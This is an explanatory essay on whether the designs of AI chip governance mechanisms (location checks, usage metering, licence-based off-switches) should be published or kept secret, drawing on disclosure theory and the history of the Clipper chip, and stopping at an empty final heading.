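# Open Design versus Secrecy in AI Chip Governance Mechanisms

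## What the mechanisms are, and which parts could be published

A governance mechanism for AI chips is hardware, firmware or software, on or beside a chip, that verifies or restricts where or how the chip is used. These chips are accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that data centres use to train and run large AI models. Researchers and legislators have proposed such mechanisms mainly to enforce export controls, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China but smugglers still move them there. Some also hope the mechanisms could be used to check compliance with domestic rules or a future treaty on AI.

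Most chip security protects a machine's user from somebody else. In AI chip governance, the user may be the attacker, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The chip has to report something, or stop working, against the wishes of a person who physically possesses it and can take it to a laboratory. Publishing the design therefore gives it to the party it constrains, but keeping it secret also hides it from people who might have found its mistakes and from foreign buyers who want to know what else the chip does.

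Congress may soon force the choice through the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism". The act was under negotiation in November 2026 as part of the annual US defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 committee text that defines the mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism", which doesn't specify how to engineer it. The chip industry's association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

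### Three kinds of mechanism

Location verification usually means timing a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a private key stored inside, and the server measures how long the answer took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that returns within 10 milliseconds came from at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the region. A slow answer proves little, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could then assume the worst. Theft of the key is more serious, because an owner who copies it to a second device can have that device answer from an approved data centre while the chip runs elsewhere. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia is making its existing location-checking software,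 Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out GPUs.

Usage reporting covers what the chip computes. Meters count clock cycles, arithmetic operations or data moved, and the chip signs the totals so that a regulator can tell they came from the hardware. The simplest report gives the amount of computation in a training run. Reports that are harder to produce would distinguish AI training from other work, or show which data a developer used. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts many of these quantities. However, Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the counters exist for debugging and that firmware can access them, and judges that metering suitable for governance still needs research. An owner can also disguise the work without tampering with the meters, by adding irrelevant computation or splitting a run among data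 centres. This is presumably easier for an owner who knows which patterns the regulator looks for.

An operating licence makes the chip stop unless somebody keeps renewing permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, works out one version in detail:

1. A small circuit on the chip, a "security block", generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the owner.
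2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key kept elsewhere.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuitry and, if it is valid, adds to a stored allowance.
4. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance, and at zero the block halts the logic it controls. Switching the chip off also resets the allowance to zero.

The random number prevents reuse of old licences. With 128 bits, and 36 trillion licences already issued, the chance that a new number repeats an old one is about 10⁻²⁵. Petrie would put thousands of blocks on each chip, so that an attacker must defeat most of them without breaking the chip. Ten thousand would take up about 0.5% of an H100. An authoriser can also make licence renewal depend on installing security updates, a benefit listed in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American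 Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Nvidia objects to such mechanisms, saying in a statement reported by Export Compliance Daily (2025) that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

### What the mechanisms rest on

All of these depend on a few standard components. Firmware is the low-level code that runs on a chip's own controllers, and the manufacturer usually signs it. The root of trust is the small part of the chip that holds its keys and checks all other firmware before it runs. In this check, called secure boot, the chip verifies the manufacturer's signature at power-on and does not run unsigned or altered firmware. Attestation is a statement, signed with the chip's own key, about which hardware and firmware are running. A regulator can use it to confirm remotely that a chip runs a particular version of the firmware, but not that this version does only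 what its maker claims.

An owner with a laboratory can attack these parts in several ways. Fault injection disturbs a chip's power, clock or circuitry, for instance with a voltage dip or a laser pulse, so that the chip skips or corrupts a security check. A side-channel attack measures timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions that leak information about a secret, and enough measurements may reveal a key. The owner can also edit the circuit itself with a focused ion beam, although Petrie notes that the features of the newest chips are smaller than most common editing tools can resolve.

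A secure enclosure is a casing that shows, or responds to, attempts at physical tampering. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) distinguishes tamper-evident hardware, which shows lasting marks after an attack, from tamper-proof hardware, which is meant to withstand one. It suggests that tamper-evident hardware may be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Commercial chips generally offer neither kind of protection against a well-funded attacker with physical access, and the report estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to provide it.

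### The principle of open design

The argument over publishing security designs began with military ciphers. In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. By the system he meant its material part, such as the tables, codebooks or machines, and not the key. An army has to give these materials to many people, and the enemy may capture a set in any engagement. He wanted the War Ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. Kerckhoffs's principle, in its modern form, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The opposite approach, relying on an attacker's ignorance of the design, is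 called security through obscurity.

Claude Shannon's 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* made the same assumption in its mathematics, that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon called this pessimistic and hence safe, but realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system. He also showed how to measure the value of a secret design, by counting uncertainty about the design as part of the key. If an enemy thinks three ciphers are equally likely to be in use, that uncertainty is worth log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, whereas a modern key has 128 bits or more. This measure suits ciphers better than chips, because an attacker needs laboratory time to work out an unpublished chip design, and that time is hard to express in bits.

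In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) applied the idea to computers as one of eight design principles. "The design should not be secret", they wrote, and protection should rest on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check that it is adequate for their purposes. They added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret. With a governance mechanism, the sceptical user and the attacker may be the same company, a case they did not discuss.

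They also acknowledged in a footnote that people used to military security often accept that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance but would still keep its design secret, because secrecy may significantly raise "the price of penetration, especially the risk of detection". They offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

### Secret keys and secret designs

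Everyone in this tradition allows the key to be secret, because a leaked key does less damage than a leaked design and is easier to replace. In a well-made scheme each chip has its own key, so an attacker who extracts one compromises only that chip, and the regulator can stop accepting that key and issue a new one. All chips of a generation share a design, however, and no one can take back what an attacker has learned about it.

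The cost of defeating N chips is roughly F + cN, where F is the one-time cost of working out an attack and c is the cost of repeating it on each chip. Secrecy about the design raises F, and unique keys raise c. Rohlf (2024), a critic of hardware governance, argues that a mechanism has long-term value only if the attacker's cost grows at least in proportion to the number of chips. If the chips share a software flaw, c is close to zero, but it could stay high if the attacker has to extract a unique key from each chip with custom equipment. Petrie wants to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and his main design keeps no secret on the chip because a public key is enough to check a licence.

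The distinction is less clear in practice. The authoriser's private key works on every chip with the matching public key, so Petrie recommends splitting control of the private key among several parties and using different keys for different batches. Keys can also be hard to replace. Petrie's design fixes the public key in the silicon to prevent tampering, which also prevents anyone from updating it. Kerckhoffs thought the freedom to change keys was essential, but he called it a deceptive advantage that an army should not count on during a long campaign.

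### The layers of a design

A design is open if its maker has published it for anyone to examine, even if others may not change or reuse it. The maker can decide separately for each layer whether to publish it.

| Layer | What it contains | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Thresholds, permitted places, conditions for a licence | See what the mechanism enforces, or plan work that stays just below a threshold |
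| Firmware source | The code as programmers wrote it | Search for mistakes and hidden functions |
| Compiled firmware | The machine code that the chip runs | Compare it with the source, or reverse-engineer it |
| RTL (register-transfer level code) | The human-readable description from which a digital circuit is produced | Check the logic of the circuit |
| Physical layout | The position of each transistor and wire | Compare it with images of a real chip, or choose where to probe |
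| Tamper-sensor details | Types, positions and trigger levels | Judge the coverage, or look for a way round |
| Keys | Private keys for signing, public keys for checking | With a private key, impersonate a chip or issue licences; with a public key, only check signatures |
| Manufacturing records | Who made and tested each chip and loaded its keys | Trace a substitution, or pick a supplier to bribe |
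| Reports of known flaws | Weaknesses found and their status | Patch chips, or attack those without the patch |

Publishing one layer may prove little if buyers can't check that the next layer matches it. A foreign buyer can't learn anything certain about a chip from its firmware source until the buyer can confirm that the compiled firmware came from that source. RTL has the same limitation, because the manufactured chip may not match the code. Petrie proposes auditing the final design and then taking apart and imaging a sample of manufactured chips to look for unauthorised changes.

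Withholding a layer may not keep it secret. Rohlf expects a state to extract the compiled firmware and try to obtain the source code from the company that wrote it. Confidential review is a middle course, in which selected outsiders examine an unpublished design and promise to keep it secret. Other schemes mix the layers, such as flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposal to seal an open-source guarantee processor with an AI chip in a secure enclosure.

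### The two arguments

The case for openness combines a claim about flaws, a claim about trust and a claim about leaks:

1. Designers miss flaws in their own work. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that errors which open an unwanted path do not show up in normal use, so someone has to go looking for them.
2. Publication lets more people look, and some of them will report what they find.
3. The maker can then repair the flaw, in a firmware update or in the next chip, before an attacker has made much use of it.
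4. Governments and buyers who distrust the maker will accept a mechanism only if they can check it for hidden functions, and they cannot check a design they are not allowed to see.
5. Well-resourced attackers will get hold of a widely distributed design in any case, so secrecy mostly keeps it from reviewers.
6. Therefore the maker should publish the design.

The case for secrecy starts from the attacker's budget:

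1. Part of the cost of an attack is the time it takes to learn how the mechanism works, and publication removes much of that cost.
2. A longer and clumsier attack uses up more chips and gives the defender more chances to notice it.
3. Chips in the field are hard to repair. Firmware cannot fix every flaw in the silicon, and the owner who would have to install a patch may be the person exploiting the flaw.
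4. One flaw in a shared design may open every chip that has it.
5. Defenders may not look. Examining a chip takes rare skills and expensive equipment, and an attacker has a stronger motive than a volunteer.
6. Therefore the maker should withhold the design, or at least the parts that help an attacker most.

Formal models of disclosure try to weigh these effects, and much depends on who the attacker is. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection, while an overt one attacks even if it will be seen. CNAS adds a milder setting, in which attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid being caught. Petrie designs mainly against a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion, and treats a state that openly tries to unlock its chips as the harder case.

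A seal that shows tampering can deter a covert adversary if someone inspects it. Ansari thinks this is the right standard for governance hardware and compares it to nuclear inspection. Secrecy about the sensors might strengthen the deterrent, because an attacker could not be sure they had found them all. An overt adversary would break the seal anyway, so the enclosure would have to destroy the keys or resist the attack long enough to make it too expensive. Saltzer and Schroeder had doubts about relying on detection in computers, even against covert adversaries, because a clever attacker can often erase the record of a break-in.

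## When publication helps attackers and when it helps defenders

Publishing a design makes its flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that, under the usual assumptions about how testing improves software, openness helps both equally, so it doesn't matter whether a system is open or closed. Some readers took this to mean that real open systems are no better than closed ones. Anderson replied in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* that he had meant it as a baseline. He compared it to a theorem in economics that every well-behaved auction raises the same revenue under ideal conditions. Real auctions raise very different sums, and the theorem is useful for identifying which conditions to examine.

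### Why the effects cancel

Suppose a design has many independent flaws, each with its own probability ε of turning up in a random test. Testers fix whatever they find. After t tests, a flaw with probability ε is still there with probability e^(−εt), so the obvious flaws have mostly gone and the obscure ones remain. Anderson argues that in a large, well-tested system the number of flaws near each value of ε was originally about K/ε, which puts equal numbers in each tenfold range of difficulty. K depends on the quality of the original work, and a lower K is better. The chance that the next test finds a flaw is then

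∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K ∫ e^(−εt) dε = K/t.

Now close the design, so that every flaw becomes λ times harder to find. Each ε becomes ε/λ, and the chance becomes

∫ (ε/λ) · (K/ε) · e^(−εt/λ) dε = (K/λ) · (λ/t) = K/t.

With K = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing, a person searching an open design has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a flaw in the next hour. If closing the design makes finding flaws five times harder, those 10,000 hours are equivalent to only 2,000 and leave more flaws behind. Someone with the full design would then have a 1 in 2,000 chance per hour. But the attacker doesn't have the design either, so the chance is divided by five, back to 1 in 10,000. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software.

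### Breaking the symmetry

The cancellation holds only if λ is the same for both sides. If the two sides differ, an attacker needs roughly λT/K hours to find a flaw, where λ is the attacker's own handicap and T is the testing already done, measured in hours with a full view of the design. The table uses K = 1 and invented but plausible hours, with the vendor's engineers testing for 10,000 hours and outsiders for 30,000. Keeping the design closed slows ordinary attackers and outside testers fivefold (λ = 5), but does not slow a state attacker that has reverse-engineered the design (λ = 1).

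| Design and testing | Effective hours of testing (T) | Hours an ordinary attacker needs | Hours a state attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, outsiders test it | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Open, but outsiders spend only 2,000 hours | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Closed even to the vendor's testers (Anderson's ideal case) | 8,000 | 40,000 | 8,000 |
| Closed, insiders see the source and outsiders test without it | 16,000 | 80,000 | 16,000 |
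| Closed, only insiders test it | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |

A vendor's own engineers can always see the source, so keeping it closed slows ordinary attackers, who need 80,000 hours rather than 40,000, without slowing those engineers. Anderson recognised this advantage but thought it would soon disappear, because a big software product may have tens of thousands of outside testers and only dozens inside. But few people outside an AI chip's manufacturer have the skills and equipment to test it, so insiders probably do most of the useful testing.

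The result reverses when the attacker is a state. A closed design that only insiders have tested is broken after 10,000 hours, a quarter of the time for the open one. Reverse engineering adds time, but it would have to take 30,000 hours to make up the difference. In general, a closed design tested only by insiders beats an open one only if the attacker's λ is greater than the open design's total testing hours divided by the insiders' hours, here 40,000/10,000, or 4. If outsiders would contribute only 2,000 hours, a λ above 1.2 is enough. A vendor that publishes a design nobody reads therefore helps attackers and gains almost nothing.

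Anderson also assumes that whoever finds a flaw gets it fixed, but attackers may hoard flaws or sell them. If two-thirds of the outside hours come from people who don't report the flaws they find, the open design benefits from 20,000 hours rather than 40,000. Vendors can also be slow to fix flaws that are reported. Anderson describes one that spent the entire grace period before publication arguing over which department was to blame.

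Keeping a design closed may also change who looks for flaws in it. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hunters who choose between an open system, which is free to examine, and a closed one, which is not. Some hunters report the flaws they find and others exploit them, which usually brings a larger reward. Malicious hunters are therefore more willing to bear the cost of examining the closed system, and they make up a larger share of those who find flaws in it. In the simplest version, with two hunters, the proof requires the malicious hunter's reward to be at least twice that cost. Otherwise both hunters may ignore the closed system. Park and Park also calculate how many hunters are enough for the result when a fifth of them are malicious. The number ranges from 6 to 4,303, depending on how much the two groups' rewards differ, how much skill improves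 a hunter's chance of being first, and how costly the closed system is to examine.

The argument fits AI chips fairly well in one respect, since secrecy deters a graduate student much more than a government. But the proof assumes that at least some well-meaning hunters can examine the open system for free. They can read published RTL for free, whereas testing a physical chip against fault injection takes a laboratory whether or not the design is public. The model also covers only the discovery of flaws, and for chips much of the trouble comes afterwards.

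If a flaw is in the silicon, an honest report can't remove it from chips already sold, so outside testing after manufacture adds nothing to T for those chips. In the example, publishing after manufacture would cut an ordinary attacker's work from 50,000 hours to 10,000, and to almost nothing once somebody publishes a working attack. Publishing before manufacture would let the vendor use all 40,000 hours. This seems a strong reason to decide when to publish as well as how much.

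The effect of publication also depends on the size of the system. Anderson gives the example of a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on its own. An attacker finds one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that these include the attacker's is 0.1%. Review cannot fix a system with that many flaws. However, K/t holds only for systems with enough flaws for statistics to work, and governance logic could be very small, as in Petrie's security blocks. Reviewers might find every logical flaw in a small circuit, and each fix would remove a large share of the flaws an attacker could use.

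### Whether searching uses up the flaws

All of this assumes that fixing flaws leaves noticeably fewer for attackers to find. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for this effect in a US government index of software vulnerabilities. He counted the flaws found in each quarter after release in Windows NT 4.0 (111 in total), Solaris 2.5.1 (106) and two open-source products, FreeBSD 4.0 (39) and Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51). None of the four showed a statistically significant fall in the number found per quarter. He then grouped flaws by the year in which programmers had introduced them, and only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. When he pooled all the data, which he thought exaggerated the decline, the fitted curve implied that half the flaws would be found in a little under three years.

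Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found more encouraging results in *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years. Reports of flaws present from the start of the period became rarer, but slowly, and the median lifetime of those flaws was at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD's developers care more than most about security, so this may be close to the best case. A decline this slow is still a problem for a chip whose useful life is only a few years.

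Rescorla also asked when a finder should disclose a flaw. If p is the probability that an attacker would rediscover it, disclosure reduces the harm only when

p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public,

where C_private is the damage from attackers who know the flaw before the public does and C_public is the damage after publication. If p is 10%, private exploitation must do more than nine times the damage of public exploitation. He doubted that it usually did, partly because users patch slowly and partly because victims notice break-ins, so that secrets leak. He quotes an estimate of about a month from discovery to disclosure.

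For AI chips, both sides of this inequality change. The chip's owner is the attacker, so there is no victim to notice the exploitation, and it could stay private for years. A government that secretly unlocked 10,000 chips might also do most of the damage that anyone could do with the flaw. Both points favour disclosing the flaw, at least to someone who can act on it. But if the flaw can't be fixed, C_public is very large. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study of software, found that full disclosure of flaws sped up the spread of attacks and let them reach more of their targets.

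These studies concern flaws rather than designs, and a vendor can publish its design while asking finders to report flaws in confidence. The vendor should still expect flaws to be found in clusters. Anderson gives the example of the processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs. They had been around for some 20 years without a reported flaw, but this was weak evidence that they were secure, because hardly anyone outside the payment industry had paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, which made the technology largely ineffective.

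### Swire's model: how much does each attack teach?

Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, wanted to know why soldiers hide their defences and cryptographers publish theirs. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) says that whether hiding works depends on whether attackers come once or repeatedly, how much they learn from each attempt, and whether they tell each other. For example, a pit covered with leaves works on the first trespasser, but anyone who survives or watches will walk round it next time and may tell others where it is. Hiding works very poorly for mass-market software because a hacker can try one copy after another. Even if 11 of 12 ways into a program freeze it for good, the hacker can buy more copies and keep trying.

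The owner of a stack of AI chips is in much the same position, except that the copies are expensive. Suppose that 11 of 12 methods of attack destroy the chip and that a chip costs $30,000. An attacker who tries them in random order loses 5.5 chips on average, or $165,000. That might stop a small smuggler, but Petrie's reference attacker is a secret project with about $1 billion. The owner can make attempts in its laboratory as often as it likes, and members of one team share everything they learn. By Swire's criteria, hiding the chip's defences should not delay such an attacker for long.

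He makes an exception for surveillance. A hidden camera, unlike a pit, doesn't reveal itself when it works, so a trespasser can walk past it many times and learn nothing. A tamper sensor that wipes the keys at once works like the pit, because the attacker sees which action set it off. A sensor that silently records the event for an inspector to read months later is closer to the camera, although an owner can still find it by taking a spare chip apart. The best candidate for secrecy is information that stays on the regulator's servers, such as the patterns that make the regulator suspect a false location report. The owner can't take those servers apart, and each probe risks drawing attention.

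The published 2004 version of Swire's model, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, weighs how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Disclosure helps defenders most when many third parties use a system and nobody can warn only the friendly ones. It helps them least in an army, which knows who its members are and can order them to change their defences. AI chips fall somewhere in between. Usually only the manufacturer can sign a firmware fix, so a confidential report helps the repair nearly as much as a public one, but outsiders still need to see the design to find anything to report. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the model "semi-mathematical" because its variables are only high or low, so it can't be used to estimate how long a given secret delays attackers.

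### Pavlovic's defence of obscurity

Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, disputes Kerckhoffs's principle. He treats security as a game in which each side has secrets, like a hand of cards, and a type, meaning its habits and methods. A key is a secret, and the design of the lock is part of the defender's type. Cryptographers assume that attackers know the defender's type, but Pavlovic thinks a defender can improve its odds by hiding its type and studying the attacker's.

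He illustrates this with a game in which two players with equal forces push at each other's borders. The defender loses if it only pushes back, because the attacker can see where the defence is thinnest. It wins in the long run by giving up a little ground as bait and watching what the attacker does there, provided it starts with enough ground and the attacker keeps taking the bait.

This doesn't transfer well to a chip in the attacker's laboratory. The owner can examine the whole chip, while the regulator sees only what the chip sends back, and the owner can disconnect it before starting. The regulator might still learn something from chips that stop reporting or used chips that are found damaged, but it would be playing Pavlovic's losing strategy most of the time.

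His other idea, which is more interesting for hardware, is that an attack can be easy to run but very hard to think of. He calls the difficulty of thinking of it logical complexity, and defines this roughly as the computing time needed to derive the attack from a description of the system, using one of the shortest programs that can do so. He imagines a cipher that anyone could break easily with the right method, but where finding that method would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. A proof carried a $1 million prize, so he suggests the cipher could safely guard a bank account holding that much.

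Despite its title, Pavlovic's paper gives little support for withholding a design. He assumes that attackers can read the system's code, because reverse engineering generally works and because theorists have proved that the code of some programs can't be hidden. The obscurity he has in mind is the difficulty of devising an attack, which would remain after the design was published. Circuits are harder to reverse-engineer than programs, so a chip design may stay secret longer than his examples suggest. He leaves much of the theory to future work, and it offers no practical way to calculate the logical complexity of attacking a real chip. AI tools that search for flaws presumably make attacks easier to devise.

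### One secret in a million chips

Pavlovic uses the DVD as an example of obscurity in practice. Every disc had to carry the key that unlocked it for players to work, and the protection depended on users not knowing where to find it. Once somebody worked out the system and shared a program, people with no skill could copy discs.

A chip designer can make the same mistake. Suppose a regulator has a million chips in the field, an attacker spends $5 million working out how to extract a secret from one, and each further extraction costs $10,000.

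| | One secret shared by all chips | A separate key in each chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chips exposed by one successful extraction | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Cost of unlocking 10,000 chips | About $5 million | About $105 million |
| Cost per unlocked chip | About $500 | About $10,500 |
| Keys the regulator must replace after one extraction | All of them | One |

The difference is larger still if extraction is unreliable. If it works once in 100 attempts and otherwise destroys the chip, an attacker facing a shared secret loses about 99 chips and can then unlock all the rest. With separate keys, unlocking 10,000 chips would take about a million attempts, one for every chip in the field. A defence that occasionally fails can therefore protect separate keys very well, though it is almost useless for a shared secret.

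Separate keys help only while extracting each one stays expensive. They also do not protect a confidential design, which is a secret shared by a million chips and known to many employees and contractors. In one model in *Models for Managing Secrets*, the likelihood of a leak rises with the square of the number of people who know the secret. On that assumption, a design known to 1,000 engineers is 10,000 times as likely to leak as one known to ten, as long as the probabilities stay small.

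### What would decide the question

For a particular mechanism, the choice depends on facts that a regulator could find out or at least estimate:

- **The attacker's handicap.** How much longer does the likeliest attacker take without the design? The range of 3 to 5 comes from software. A vendor could measure λ for a chip by giving one team the design and another only the chip, and comparing how long they take.
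- **The reviewers.** How many skilled hours would outsiders really spend, compared with the vendor's own? Paying reviewers can raise this number, so it isn't fixed.
- **The finders' habits.** Would people who find flaws report them, and would the vendor act on the reports?
- **Repair.** Can the vendor fix a flaw after manufacture, and can the owner refuse the fix? If the flaw is permanent, outside review has to come before production.
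- **The cost of failure.** Does a failed attempt destroy a chip or alert the regulator, or can the owner simply try again?
- **The prize.** Does one success open one chip or all of them? A mechanism that fails everywhere once its design is known needs a different design, because a state will probably learn the secret during the chips' working life.

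## The Clipper chip: a secret cipher in a government-designed chip

The Clipper chip was an encryption chip that the US government designed in the early 1990s to keep phone calls private from everyone except officials with legal authority to listen. Like a governance mechanism on an AI chip, it had to enforce a rule against its own user. The government kept the chip's cipher secret for five years and then published it, which let outsiders check how good the design was.

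As Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the project began with a device AT&T announced in 1992 to scramble ordinary phone calls with DES, the public standard cipher of the time. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly planned an alternative, and AT&T adopted it in return for a large government order. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the chip on 16 April 1993 as part of a voluntary programme.

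### How the chip gave officials access

A call between two Clipper phones worked like this:

1. The phones agreed on a session key, which was new for every call, and passed it to their chips.
2. The calling chip encrypted a copy of the session key with its unit key, which was different in every chip. Two federal agencies each held half of the information needed to rebuild that unit key, an arrangement called key escrow.
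3. The chip added its serial number and a checksum, a short number computed from the other data. It then encrypted all of this with a family key that every chip shared. The result was the law enforcement access field (LEAF), which the chip sent at the start of the call.
4. The receiving chip checked the LEAF and would not decrypt the call without a valid one.
5. An official with a wiretap order could open the LEAF with the family key, read the serial number, get both halves of the unit key from the agencies and recover the session key.

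The cipher, called Skipjack, had an 80-bit key, compared with 56 bits for DES, and encrypted each block of data in 32 rounds. The chip's tamper-resistant casing was meant to stop anyone from extracting Skipjack, the family key or the checksum method.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the system a federal standard in February 1994 without disclosing Skipjack or the LEAF method. A company needed a security clearance and an agreement with the NSA to learn the details. A member of NIST's advisory board called the standard "content-free" (quoted in Froomkin 1995, *Why the Government Wants EES to Replace DES*).

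### Why Skipjack was secret

The White House said only that secrecy would "protect the security of the key escrow system". *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993), written by outside experts who reviewed the cipher, gave more detail. Anyone who knew the cipher could build a device that worked with genuine Clipper phones but sent no proper LEAF, and so get strong encryption without police access. Skipjack also used techniques from ciphers that protected classified data, and the NSA did not want foreigners to study them.

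Neither reason concerned the privacy of calls. The reviewers assumed that an attacker would know how the cipher worked and still expected it to resist attack. Skipjack therefore satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle, and only the access function relied on obscurity.

Secrecy also made the system expensive. A software version would have revealed the cipher, so every user had to buy a chip. AT&T's Clipper device cost over $1,000, while software encryption was becoming almost free.

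### Five reviewers and their critics

To reassure buyers, NIST invited 11 outside experts to examine Skipjack, provided they obtained a security clearance and kept its workings secret. Six declined, according to Gomes (1993) in *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe*. The other five met at a government-linked research centre from 21 to 23 June 1993. Skipjack's designer described the whole algorithm and the reason for each feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team explained how his staff had tried to break it. Other staff briefed them on the LEAF, how keys were made and the chip's protection against reverse engineering.

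The reviewers ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer, looked for weak keys and tried differential cryptanalysis, which studies how differences between two messages carry through a cipher. They published their report on 28 July, with three conclusions:

- Skipjack's key has 24 more bits than a DES key. If computing costs halve every 18 months, breaking Skipjack by trying every key would take 36 years to become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993.
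- There was no significant risk of a faster attack.
- The cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy.

Brickell and colleagues admitted that they had no time for an evaluation on the NSA's scale and had concentrated on reviewing the agency's own work. The NSA had used dozens of evaluators, many of them for at least a year. Twenty people working for a year would put in about 40,000 hours, compared with 1,000 for five people working full-time for five weeks. The panel could therefore vouch for the NSA's process but was unlikely to find a subtle flaw that the NSA had missed.

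Jim Bidzos, a critic whose company sold a rival encryption system, told Gomes that there were "a million other places" to intercept messages, including the hardware. Buyers also could not confirm that the chip contained the cipher the panel had seen. One of the five panel members was also working on AT&T's Clipper phone, as the panel noted in its report.

A letter from NIST made the panel look even less independent. Sobel (1993) reports in *NIST Explains Clipper "Review"* that a civil-liberties group had asked for the panel's records. NIST replied that it had none and that any records would be at the NSA. It said it had convened the experts so that they could satisfy themselves about the cipher, "in order to encourage widespread acceptance of it in the marketplace". NIST argued that the law that opens advisory panels to public scrutiny did not apply because the experts were not advising the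 government.

The reviewers put off judging the rest of the system, including the LEAF, until a final report, because parts of it were still being designed. The first serious flaw an outsider made public was in the LEAF.

### The 16-bit checksum

Matt Blaze was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when NSA staff came to brief his group. They let him and a colleague post a summary online, invited him to their headquarters and gave him prototype cards containing a later version of the chip, intended for email and files. They also agreed that he could publish whatever he found.

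He looked at how the chip enforced the LEAF. A receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it couldn't check whether the LEAF contained the right session key. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, which a random LEAF had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender who kept trying would eventually find a LEAF that the receiving chip accepted, and an official who opened it would find meaningless numbers.

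In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) measured 38 milliseconds per attempt on the prototype card, so the method would take about 42 minutes on average, or under 45 seconds with 60 cards. He judged 42 minutes too long for setting up a phone call but possibly acceptable for email, fax or stored files, and he built a working file-storage program to demonstrate this. He also expected that somebody could distribute the method as a software patch that users could install with little or no skill.

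Blaze did this without knowing Skipjack, the family key or the checksum formula, and without opening the chip. Secrecy had made it harder to build a compatible device, but he used a genuine one. The secrecy did slow him down, because without the family key he found no faster method than trial and error. But every interoperable chip contained the same family key, so anyone who extracted it and the checksum method from one chip could presumably have forged a LEAF for any call immediately.

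NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from June 1994, said that government researchers had known users could defeat the access feature with enough effort. A technical fact sheet, which Ferguson (1994) reposted in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, explains why the checksum was so short. Industry engineers at first opposed any checksum, because transmission errors could make the chip reject a genuine LEAF. They accepted one on the condition that the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The encrypted session key took 80 bits, and the serial number grew from 25 bits to 32 to allow for several manufacturers, which left 16 for the checksum.

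The designers considered this adequate for telephones, and Blaze mostly agreed. But the NSA then reused the chip's design in cards for email, where a delay of 42 minutes matters much less. NIST said the production cards would have extra safeguards.

After discussions with his colleague Steve Bellovin, Blaze suggested a better design that kept the LEAF at 128 bits. It would leave out 16 bits of the encrypted session key, which a wiretapper's computer could find by trial in a few seconds, and use the space to lengthen the checksum to 32 bits. At 38 milliseconds per attempt, forging a LEAF on one card would then take about five years on average. If the NSA had published the LEAF's layout and invited comments before manufacture, somebody might well have suggested this in time. At least one other person saw the problem once the checksum's 16-bit length was public. Blaze credits Ken Shirriff with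 raising it in an online discussion group in January 1994.

Even with a longer checksum, two cooperating users could have avoided sending a usable LEAF or encrypted their messages a second time with another cipher. Blaze doubted that an escrow system could be both generally useful and able to prevent all such evasion.

### What publication revealed

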